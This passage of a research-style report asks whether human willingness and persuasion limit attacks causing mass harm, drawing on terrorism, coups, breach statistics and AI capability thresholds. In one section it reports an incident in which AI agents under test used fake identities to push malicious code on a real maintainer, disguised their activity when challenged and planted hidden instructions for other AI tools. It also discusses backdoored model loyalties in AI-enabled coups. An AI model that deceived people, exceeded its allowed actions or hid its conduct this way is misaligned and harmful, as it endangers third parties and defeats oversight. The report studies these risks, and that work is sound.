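The attribution to Ivins is also less certain than the department's wording suggests. *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), a National Academies committee's review of the evidence for the FBI, states its main finding in its title. The genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in Ivins's care, but the FBI had not fully explored other explanations. The committee's chair, Alice Gast, said the science was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The committee took no position on anyone's guilt. The *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* says the agencies' case had always rested on the whole investigation. The argument about unwilling experts is unaffected if another skilled individual sent the letters, but if a group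 or a state did, the attack would no longer be an example of one person acting where hundreds of others did not.

The experts' restraint may also reflect how they became experts. People who spend decades in a laboratory have usually chosen a career they do not want to lose, and employers have repeatedly decided to keep them. NSABB, an American advisory board on biosecurity, judged in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) that the insider threat was uncertain but "likely quite small based on history". It credited local institutions with screening staff well, because very few people failed the government's security check. But few people would also fail if hardly any dangerous people applied. Either way, willing people may not be as scarce among those who acquire the same abilities from a machine, without the career or the colleagues.

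The anthrax letters support the claim that willingness is scarce, but they are not evidence about persuasion. In the Justice Department's account, Ivins feared for the vaccine research he had worked on for more than 20 years, and he had severe psychological problems. Nobody recruited him, and he needed no accomplice, so he avoided the problems of trust and coordination that any larger plot faces.

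### How each accomplice adds risk

Members of a secret group have to be willing, and each also has to trust that the others will keep quiet. Suppose that each member has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot, whether through carelessness, remorse or a deal with the police, and that these chances are independent. A plot with n members then stays secret with probability

0.95^n

If each member independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a plot, a group of 20 has about a 36 per cent chance of keeping it secret, but more members can also do more work. If capacity equals the number of members, and exposure reduces it to zero, then expected capacity is n × 0.95^n. The table compares this with a group whose members each have a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot.

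| Members | Stays secret (5% risk each) | Expected capacity | Stays secret (1% risk each) | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 77% | 3.9 | 95% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 60% | 6.0 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 20 | 36% | 7.2 | 82% | 16.4 |
| 40 | 13% | 5.1 | 67% | 26.8 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6 | 37% | 36.6 |

At a 5 per cent risk, expected capacity peaks at 19 or 20 members. Each recruit beyond that lowers expected capacity, however eager the recruit is. Cutting the risk to 1 per cent moves the peak to about 100 members and makes it five times as high. A group that has reached 20 members at the higher risk is therefore limited by a lack of trust rather than a lack of recruits.

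These figures leave out the people who refuse to join, who could also reveal the plot. If one person in five agrees, finding 20 members means approaching 100 people, and if each of them carries the 5 per cent risk, the chance that the plot stays secret is only 0.6 per cent. A recruiter who persuaded one in two would need to approach only 40 people to form a group of the same size, and the chance of secrecy would be about 13 per cent, more than 20 times as high. This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to think that persuasiveness matters to a secret group, though the effect is much smaller if people who refuse seldom report the approach.

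Organisers can partly avoid the problem by asking people they already know. Branwen quotes the psychiatrist Marc Sageman on militant groups in provincial university towns that recruited heavily through kinship and tribal bonds. A relative who declines is presumably less likely than a stranger to call the police. But organisers have a limited number of relatives, so this method produces small groups, and it does not supply a specialist whom nobody in the family knows.

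Real risks are not independent either. A single informer may expose everybody, and a group divided into cells may lose only one of them. Still, the effect the arithmetic predicts does seem to occur. Jenkins writes that would-be jihadists in the United States must worry that any new partner is an undercover agent, which keeps their conspiracies tiny. Good Authority's *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly?* similarly links American policing to lone attackers being both more common and deadlier than groups there. Distrust can also extend to money. According to Branwen, Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy and later his successor, criticised followers in Yemen for buying a new fax machine when a used one would have done.

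### Coups and the expectation of winning

Willing and trustworthy people may still hold back until they see what others do. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 attempted military coups between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and interviewed participants for 300 hours. As Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains, he treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing, rather than as a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins. Officers fear ending up on the losing side or starting a civil war, so they join whichever side they expect to win, even if they disagree with it. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, for example by seizing the main radio station, and they may bluff senior officers into thinking that most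 of the army has already changed sides. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook, and higher-ranking plotters are better at it. The same method can defeat a coup. War on the Rocks describes how Boris Yeltsin's camp spread misinformation in 1991 that the Soviet plotters were losing their troops, until the plotters doubted that anyone would obey them and called off their assault on the parliament.

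### What else could keep attacks rare

Policing reduces the number of attacks, but probably not by enough to hide a large number of willing people. Jenkins reports that American police and federal investigators stopped more than three quarters of the plots after September 2001. If the 25 attackers he counts were the remaining quarter, roughly 100 people would have attacked without the police, or one in 600 of his pool. Policing would then explain a factor of about four, which leaves most of the gap between the pool and the number of attackers unexplained. Kurzman counts fewer than 200 Muslim Americans involved in violent plots in the decade after 2001, most of them overseas, and also concludes that the low level of violence must be due mainly to the millions who ignored the call to violence.

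Deterrence is harder to measure, because people who give up an idea before telling anyone leave no record. Jenkins thinks that arrests probably discouraged others but accepts that nobody can prove it. Some people who seem unwilling may have been willing but afraid of prison, or unable to find a partner they trusted. Kurzman describes Mohammed Taheri-Azar, who decided to carry out an attack without any recruiter but gave up on a pistol permit when he found that three friends would have to vouch for his character. In 2006 he attacked students in North Carolina by other means, injuring nine people and killing nobody.

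None of these cases shows that better persuasion would have ended the shortage. Al-Qaeda's propaganda reached a very large audience over many years, and hardly anyone responded. Perhaps the propaganda was bad and a better version would have found many more recruits, or perhaps most people will not kill strangers whatever they are told, and even excellent propaganda would have added few. Jenkins leans towards the second explanation, arguing that people who already want jihadist material seek it out and that it is very hard to talk an unreceptive person into murder from a distance. He allows, though, that long exposure may make violence less repugnant. The coups Singh studied are the best evidence here that communication can decide an outcome, but the officers in them were already armed and in position, and much of the plotters' credibility came from their rank.

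Because so few men responded, even a small effect could also matter. Doubling the number of attackers in Jenkins's count would have taken only 25 more men out of 60,000 over nearly 16 years. Propaganda could have done that by moving one in every 2,400 of the men who had not already acted, and an opinion survey of 1,000 people would almost certainly miss so small a change.

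## The case that human cooperation can be bought, forced or bypassed

An organiser who cannot persuade people to help may still be able to pay them, threaten them, hide what they are helping with, or use a machine in their place. People who stress these alternatives accept that mass harm often needs human help but doubt that it often needs persuasion. On their view, persuasion is the binding constraint only where every alternative fails or is worse than persuasion, given the expense, effort and risk of exposure. A tool that makes it easier to persuade a guard therefore changes nothing if bribing the guard is still the better option.

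### Which of these count as manipulation

Bribes and threats bypass persuasion, so neither an honest bribe nor a threat the attacker can carry out is manipulation. Either becomes partly manipulation if the attacker lies, for instance by promising money they won't pay. Exploiting a software flaw or using a machine involves no manipulation, because nobody has to agree to anything.

Hiding a task's purpose is manipulation because it works by deception, so an attacker who tricks helpers instead of winning them over is still using a kind of persuasion. But much concealment takes no eloquence. Leaders who divide a job into harmless-looking parts can simply give orders, as Aum Shinrikyo's leaders did to the members who staffed its production sites. A more persuasive AI would add little in such cases, but it would help more with outsiders who ask questions before agreeing, such as a supplier who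 wants to know what an order is for.

### What money and force can buy

In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support staff to copy customers' records. According to its notice to the attorney general of Maine, the theft affected 69,461 people. The thieves did not get passwords, but they planned to use the records to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million for their silence. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information about them. The company estimated that the theft would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

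The criminals here paid support workers to copy records instead of deceiving them, then used the records to deceive other people. They could approach many workers and needed only a few to accept. But somebody who copies records for cash can believe that nobody will die as a result. Many people who would take that bribe would presumably refuse to help with mass killing at any price, unless the attacker hid the purpose, which would mean relying on manipulation again. Paid helpers are also unreliable, because they may betray the plotters to the police for money, as Mueller's account of a nuclear plot makes clear.

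Force has a different limit, because coercing one person takes several others who are willing to help. In October 1990 the IRA held the families of three men hostage and made the men drive bombs to army posts in Northern Ireland. The bombs killed six soldiers and one of the drivers. The IRA didn't need drivers who were willing to risk dying, but it did need committed gunmen to seize and guard each family. The revulsion even among its own supporters was so strong that it soon largely gave up the method.

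Governments face the same limit on a larger scale. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume observed that a sultan could drive his subjects by force but had to lead his own guards by their opinion.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could free rulers from depending even on their guards. Today a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to produce, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do all this work, a ruler could replace these people with machines that obey one person. The machines also wouldn't wait to see which side was winning, as officers did in the coups Singh studied.

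Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways AI could replace the human cooperation that a coup normally needs. A head of state might openly put loyal AI systems into the army and the civil service. Somebody with access to a system's training might give it a hidden loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the institution that bought it until the coup began. A small group might keep the most capable systems for itself and use them for planning, weapons design and cyber attacks that nobody else could match. Davidson and his co-authors also list persuasion among the useful abilities, so even the leading argument for bypassing people leaves persuasion a role.

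Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming a plotter. They argue that states and economies have served people's interests partly because they depended on people's labour, taxes and military service. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI, and each replacement gives them less reason to pay attention to the people replaced. They cite a scenario by Critch and Russell (2023) in which automated companies increasingly trade with one another, by preference, until they form an economy that can run without humans, and humanity dies out. In that scenario, this happens without anyone recruiting or persuading people to help.

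One reply is that people would first have to hand the work over to AI. Generals would have to connect AI to weapons and legislators would have to fund it, while soldiers and officials could still object. Persuasion might matter a great deal then, well before any coup. But a general who fears that a rival army will automate first needs little persuasion.

A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who seizes power by replacing people with AI has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it. In the commenter's view, this would make it very easy for a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from its owner's, to take power for itself. Developers might also train AI systems to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, much as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. *AI-enabled coups* recommends this, and Anthropic asks it of its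 model Claude in the model's constitution (2026). But such training is a weak safeguard against whoever controls it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for their shared assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their power. This assumption is doubtful if power grids, chip factories and laboratories depend on the same institutions that decay in these scenarios, because a collapse could come before machines could replace everybody. No country has yet run an army or a civil service without people, so the argument from automation remains a forecast.

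Small groups could benefit much sooner, because they don't need to replace a whole army. If an AI could do a specialist's work, a group wouldn't have to recruit a specialist who might inform on it. This advantage is smaller if the company that runs the AI monitors its customers.

### How intruders get into computers

Substitutes for persuasion are easiest to measure in computer break-ins. An intruder can exploit a software flaw, log in with stolen credentials, or deceive an employee, and investigators record which of these happened in thousands of cases a year.

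Two widely used annual reports count the ways breaches begin. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the American telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025 that exposed data to someone with no right to it. Verizon collected them from police forces, security firms and other contributors, and classifies each by the earliest action it can establish. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, covers attacks that Mandiant itself investigated during 2025. Its percentages are shares of the cases in which Mandiant could tell how the intruder got in.

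| How the intrusion began | Verizon, 2026 report | Verizon, 2025 report | Mandiant, 2025 cases | Mandiant, 2024 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 20% | 32% | 33% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 22% | 9% | 16% |
| Deceived person | 22% | 16% (phishing only) | 17% | 14% (email only) |

Verizon's 22 per cent for deception consists of 16 per cent for phishing, where the attacker sends a message and hopes for a response, and 6 per cent for pretexting, where the attacker uses a false story in a conversation with the victim. Mandiant's 17 per cent consists of 11 per cent for voice phishing and 6 per cent for email phishing. By both counts, intruders exploited software flaws more often than they deceived people.

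The changes over time are less clear than the shares themselves. Verizon began tracking pretexting as a way into systems only this year, which moved some cases out of the credentials category. On the old count, the share for stolen credentials would have fallen to 16 per cent, not 13. The rise in the share for software flaws is also uncertain, because Mandiant's figure hardly moved. Verizon had added contributors and collected data in bulk from large, publicly known extortion campaigns. A single campaign that uses one flaw against hundreds of companies adds hundreds of breaches to the count, so part of the rise may come from changes in the sample.

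Part of it probably comes from slow repairs. Organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws on an official American list of flaws that attackers already use, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median repair time rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the data come from before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so slower repairs had made the technical route easier for intruders even without AI.

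Email phishing fell from 22 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6 per cent in 2025, while voice phishing rose to become the second most common way for attackers to gain access. Mandiant notes that automated defences are much worse at stopping a live conversation than an email. Voice phishing needs somebody who can talk convincingly, so it is the kind of deception where a persuasive AI could save an attacker the most labour.

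Both counts probably understate deception, because some stolen passwords were first obtained by tricking their owners. If every stolen credential had been obtained that way, deception would account for 35 per cent of Verizon's breaches, slightly more than software flaws, but only 26 per cent of Mandiant's, still less than software flaws. Orlando (2026), in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026*, makes a similar comparison and adds that Verizon's four categories cover only 66 per cent of first steps. He works for a company that sells protection against stolen logins, which gives him an interest in the answer, but his arithmetic is correct.

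People's logins play a much larger role when breaches are counted in other ways. Verizon finds misused credentials at some point in 39 per cent of breaches, three times the share that began with them. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) finds that weaknesses in how organisations manage identities and logins played a material part in almost 90 per cent of its investigations. That figure does not measure persuasion, because such a weakness can be a badly configured account that involved no deception.

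Bribes hardly show up in either count. Verizon excludes deliberate misuse by insiders from its figures on how breaches begin, and a case like Coinbase's would usually count as such misuse. Mandiant puts malicious insiders at 6 per cent, but most of them were North Korean IT workers, who typically deceive employers by applying under false identities. Mandiant also found evidence of criminals bribing employees and contractors for their credentials, but gives no number. Paying other criminals is probably more common. In ransomware cases, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), the most frequent starting point, at 30 per cent, was access that another group had gained and then sold or handed over. The buyer doesn't need to persuade anyone, although the seller may have deceived someone to get that access.

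The ranking reverses for cloud services. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing accounted for 23 per cent of the cloud break-ins Mandiant investigated, email phishing for 15 per cent and software flaws for only 6 per cent. This is probably because a cloud provider can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, which leaves the customers' staff as the easier way in. As expected when attackers have alternative routes, deceiving people becomes more important as the technical route closes.

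### Two attempts to win over a maintainer

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, decides whether to accept it. Two attacks on such projects took very different approaches to the maintainer.

XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it largely alone for years. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful contributions. Other accounts, which security researchers suspect were fake, complained about the project's slow pace and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan gradually gained the authority to publish new versions and, in early 2024, hid a backdoor (a secret means of access) in two of them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins on a test machine were slightly slow, and announced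 it on 29 March 2024. By then the altered versions had mainly reached test editions of Linux. If they had spread to the ordinary editions, the attacker could have gained access to a very large number of computers.

Much of Jia Tan's work was real, and Collin had good reason to value it, but Jia Tan deceived him about its purpose. That was manipulation as this report defines it. It succeeded more through years of competent work than through clever argument, and a persuasive message alone would not have replaced that record.

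An AI agent tried something much faster in July 2026, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in an incident report the following month. AISI was testing seven models on a simulated hacking challenge. The models had internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

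Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete its task, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt had led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This only partly fits the idea that attackers turn to people when they see no technical way to succeed, because in some runs the agent behaved this way despite having the instructions it needed. AISI is also unsure when the agent recognized that it was dealing with real people.

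Jia Tan spent more than two years building a reputation, whereas all the agents' unsanctioned activity fell within four days. Fake accounts pressed the maintainer in both cases, but only Jia Tan had a history of good work. This suggests that a maintainer's trust depends on a record that takes time to build, though one success and one failure are thin evidence. The agents' failure would also be a poor guide to what an attacker could do by using a similar model deliberately and patiently. One of AISI's agents left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so an identity can outlast a single run. If AI systems could keep up hundreds of useful contributors for years, the labour behind an operation like XZ would cost much less.

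The agents also tried to bypass the maintainers by planting hidden instructions where other people's AI coding tools might read and follow them. If projects let such tools approve changes, an attacker will be able to get code accepted by manipulating the tool, without having to overcome the human caution that stopped the code in this case.

### What break-ins can show about mass harm

Intrusion figures show that substitution is common, at least in one field. They don't measure the marginal contribution of persuasion, because they give each route's share of intrusions rather than the change in risk. If AI doubled both the number of intrusions that begin with a software flaw and the number that begin with deception, their shares relative to each other would stay the same even though the risk from each had risen.

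Something like this may be under way. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 malicious users it had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. Orlando reports that 44 per cent of the AI help with gaining first access concerned phishing and 32 per cent concerned software flaws. Attackers are using AI on both routes, while phishing's share of breaches has stayed at 16 per cent. In a press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon claims that AI has shortened attacks from months to hours, but Mandiant, looking at its own cases, does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Using AI as an accomplice can also expose a plot, since Anthropic identified all 793 users, though a group running a freely available model on its own computers would avoid that kind of scrutiny.

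Intruders also need a much weaker kind of cooperation than most plots for mass killing. An employee who clicks on a link has not agreed to anything, and any of a company's thousands of employees will do. In the simulations that Orlando cites, the median response rate was 1.4 per cent for deceptive emails and 2 per cent for approaches by voice. If people respond independently, an intruder who tries 100 of them has a

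1 − 0.986^100 ≈ 76 per cent

chance of at least one response at the lower rate, and 87 per cent at the higher. The better method improves the intruder's prospects by only about 15 per cent. If a single guard controlled the only door, the same improvement would raise the chance of success by more than 40 per cent, although it would still be only one in 50. Persuasive skill therefore matters proportionally more when an attacker cannot choose another victim.

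Most of the criminals in these reports want money, and they can usually move on to an easier target. The median ransom in Verizon's data was $139,875. Even Coinbase's highest estimate of its losses, $400 million, is less than half of OpenAI's lower threshold for severe harm, $1 billion. Someone who wanted to disable a particular power grid would have fewer alternatives than a thief looking for any company that would pay, so ordinary breaches probably make substitution look easier than it would be in a catastrophic attack. The XZ backdoor had far greater reach than an ordinary breach, and whoever built it spent more than two years winning one volunteer's trust.

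## Whether the constraint moves to people as technical barriers fall

An attacker with an AI that can do a specialist's work doesn't need to recruit a specialist. Such an AI may also make an attack possible for people who could not have become or hired one. For a small group to cause a catastrophe, someone has to be both willing to kill on that scale and able to do it. Those who think technique is the bottleneck expect AI to multiply the number of people who are able, while the share who are willing stays small and fairly steady. Those who think willing people are the bottleneck reply that this share is so small that many more people could become able without many more attacks occurring.

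### Why ability and motive have seldom coincided

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that the ability and the motive to cause mass harm may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague is probably a resourceful, disciplined molecular biologist with a doctorate and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the biologist's ability without the biologist's reasons to hold back. He worries less about AI supplying any single fact than about it helping someone interactively over weeks or months, as technical support helps someone who can't fix a computer.

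Amodei accepts that there are exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and whoever sent the anthrax letters. Many terrorists are also fairly well educated, which seems to count against his view. He answers that the people who succeed at an attack requiring great ability will have that ability, even if able people are less likely than others to try. This is sound for complicated attacks, but it doesn't explain why educated people would be among the terrorists who use simple methods.

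Amodei thinks the best objection is that people might not use the ability even if they had it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent men. It might also take months of patience that most disturbed people lack. Amodei calls this flimsy protection, because ideological terrorists such as the September 2001 hijackers have been patient, and because the motive has to appear only once. He would bet against an attack happening immediately after one became widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years.

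In a footnote he observes that mass murder seems to follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, though no new technology explains the change. If he is right, an ability could go unused for years until one notorious attack made others want to copy it. Publicity would then increase the number of willing people without anyone trying to recruit them.

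### How many people are willing, and how many are able

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anybody could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. He thinks many cities would be destroyed, because among billions of people a few would act from hatred, revenge, greed or delusion, or just to see what would happen. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million and cannot be deterred. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. The one-in-a-million figure is Bostrom's judgement, and he offers no data for it.

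Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has estimated the number of able people. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he suggests that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates have the skills to assemble a virus by the most straightforward published methods. American universities had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in 20 years. He judged that at least three times as many scientists in other fields could do the same work, and that the United States trains about a third of such people, so the calculation is roughly

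(2,500 + 7,500) × 3 = 30,000

Esvelt also counts more than 1,000 "zealots" in the world, people who would want a pandemic agent to use it and whom nobody could deter. That is about one person in 8 million. This is compatible with Bostrom's rate because both figures are minimums, but it shows how imprecise these estimates are.

The 30,000 had the laboratory skill, but when Esvelt wrote, scientists knew of no virus that was likely to start a new pandemic if released. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) put the number of people with access to such a virus at zero, as far as anyone knew, and expected it to reach thousands in the near future. He repeated the caveat in an interview, Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, but changed his estimate of the number of skilled people from "perhaps" 30,000 to "at least" 30,000. On his account, one well-meant publication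 could enable thousands of them to start a pandemic overnight, without any help from AI.

Montague (2023) disputes the approach of counting individuals. Sandberg and Nelson had argued that cheaper biotechnology multiplies the number of dangerous actors. Montague replies that developing a high-consequence agent would require a research programme large enough for intelligence agencies to detect. If so, only organisations could do it, and an attacker would still have to recruit and trust a staff. AI would weaken this objection to the extent that it let a few people do the work of a whole programme.

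### An example with made-up rates

Suppose that Esvelt's 30,000 people are fully able and that one in a million of them is willing. The expected number who are both is

30,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.03

Suppose technical help makes another 270,000 people able to cause catastrophic harm. Amodei argues that they have less to lose than the experts, so assume one in 100,000 of them is willing. That adds an expected 2.70 people who are both able and willing, for a total of 2.73.

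| | Able people | Willing and able | Added by doubling willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before technical help | 30,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| After technical help | 300,000 | 2.73 | 2.73 |

On its own, technical help adds 2.70 people, far more than the 0.03 added by persuasion that doubles willingness. Once the help is available, though, the same persuasion adds 2.73 people, or 91 times as many as before. With both changes the total is 5.46, and almost half of it exists only because the two happened together. That part can't be meaningfully divided between the technology and the persuasion, because it depends on both.

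Doubling willingness doubles the total in both rows, so persuasion has the same proportional effect in each. The claim that technical progress makes persuasion matter more is therefore about how many attackers persuasion adds, not the percentage increase.

The constraint has not necessarily moved to people, either. If technical help could multiply the able group by ten again, and the newcomers were as willing as the last ones, it would add another 27 people who are both able and willing. Doubling willingness would add only 2.73, so ability would still be the scarcer input. Willingness becomes the binding constraint when the able group has little room left to grow, or when increasing ability further is much harder than increasing willingness.

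### If experts are as willing as anybody else

The factor of 91 depends heavily on the assumption that experts are a tenth as willing as the newcomers. Only that assumption changes in the next table.

| Willing among experts | Willing among newcomers | Total before | Total after | Persuasion adds more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 2.73 | 91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 10 |
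| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.9 |

If willingness is equal, the factor is the growth in the number of able people. The last row is counterintuitive but has some support, because a person set on mass killing may train for it. Esvelt thinks that a modern Kaczynski would probably study virology, and he points to Seiichi Endo, the trained virologist who started Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. If one in a million experts were willing, a group of 30,000 would have about a 3 per cent chance of containing at least one who was. Endo's case suggests a higher rate, although one case picked out afterwards can't establish what the rate is. He also joined Aum three years before it began the programme, so he may not have been willing when he joined.

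The example also assumes that persuasion doubles willingness in every group. A message might instead win over a fixed share of the people who hear it, say one extra person per million. It would then add 0.03 people before the technical help and 0.30 after it, again a tenfold increase. Which assumption is more accurate depends on whether propaganda mostly works on people who are already inclined to violence.

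### If one willing person is enough

For some catastrophes a second attacker hardly matters, because the first has already done most of the damage. What counts then is the chance that at least one person is both willing and able. If people decide independently and the expected number is m, that chance is about

1 − e^(−m)

| Expected number | Chance of at least one | Chance after doubling willingness | Gain in percentage points |
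|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 6% | 3 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 2.73 | 93% | over 99% | 6 |
| 27 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Persuasion now adds only about twice as much after the technical help as before it, not 91 times as much. Its effect peaks when the expected number of people who will do it is around 0.7, then declines because the world already contains such a person. Its proportional effect also shrinks, from doubling the chance in the first row to barely changing it in the last.

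Bostrom reasons mainly about worlds near the bottom of this table. He estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from an easy weapon of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be, so nobody knows whether it would take one willing person to devastate civilisation or several thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. With 8,000 willing people, and a required number that could be anything from one upwards, halving the residual leaves

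log 4,000 ÷ log 8,000 ≈ 0.92

of the risk, a reduction of about 8 per cent. By the same reasoning, propaganda that doubled the residual would raise the risk by only about 8 per cent. Bostrom makes an exception for the years when few people can use a new technology, such as the staff of one type of laboratory. Closer screening of applicants could then reduce the risk noticeably, so willingness matters most while ability is still rare.

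He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. This standard is far above any that AI developers use. If an attack killed several thousand people, a second attack would be about as bad as the first, so the expected number of attackers would be the better measure.

The conclusion that one person is enough is also weaker if attempts often fail. Suppose that only one in ten people who are willing and nominally able would succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.003 before the technical help and 0.273 after it. Doubling willingness raises the chance of at least one success by about 0.3 percentage points before the help and about 18 points after it, roughly 60 times as much. Aum's record of failure makes this assumption more realistic for the near future than assuming that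 every willing person succeeds.

### If AI also replaces accomplices

So far each attacker has acted alone. Suppose every would-be attacker needs one skilled accomplice, and only a tenth of them manage to recruit one. Before AI provides technical help, the expected number of attackers with the ability and help they need is 0.003, and making recruiters twice as persuasive would add another 0.003. If AI then does the accomplice's work and also makes more people capable of an attack, the expected number rises to 2.73, and better recruiting of accomplices adds nothing.

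Propaganda that creates would-be attackers becomes far more important as technical barriers fall. Doubling the number of would-be attackers would have added 0.003 before the barriers fell and adds 2.73 after, 910 times as much. So AI could make it pointless to persuade specialists while making this kind of propaganda more dangerous. The likely target of persuasion changes from a hesitant specialist to an isolated person with no relevant skill, who can act without telling anybody.

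An AI agent that started a biological weapons project unprompted would remove the need for a willing human. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that any agent has started such a project or obtained materials for one.

### What developers reported in 2026

All of this assumes that AI is enlarging the group of people with the technical ability to cause catastrophic harm, and much of the recent evidence comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses two thresholds. The first, CB-1, concerns enlarging this group. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, is close to a definition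 of replacing an accomplice. A model reaches it if it can substitute for the scarce expertise behind novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, though it said it was hard to be fully confident. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2 but called this much less clear than for earlier models. Its strongest evidence that the model had reached CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using AI to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in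 16 hours.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But all six teams used the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it, and each side had only three teams. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, none of the five teams produced a plan free of critical gaps. The model was weak at original ideas, presented plans too optimistically and often carried out requests even when it had detected flaws in them. Nobody tested its biological designs in a laboratory.

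In the willing-and-able model, the effect of AI help depends heavily on who gets it. Anthropic found in its chemical tests that users with more expertise got more out of the model, and it says that getting the best scientific work from its models still takes substantial expertise. In its system card for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gives only limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability. If AI mainly helps existing experts, it raises the success rate of the 30,000 and adds few of the 270,000. Amodei writes that models in mid-2025 may have doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Tripling the experts' success rate would be equivalent to raising the example's 0.03 to 0.09, far below 2.73.

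Anthropic's later judgements have been similar. In July it placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September it treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same protections. It also concluded that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that this conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. Such evaluations are slow to repeat, which makes it hard to keep up when a company releases a new model every few weeks.

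A more recent analysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND examined transcripts from the laboratory trial in which AI had not helped novices complete more sets of tasks. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the models often gave wrong advice, which suggests that missing tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. This makes the trial less reassuring about what novices could do in future, because developers can probably build models that give less wrong advice.

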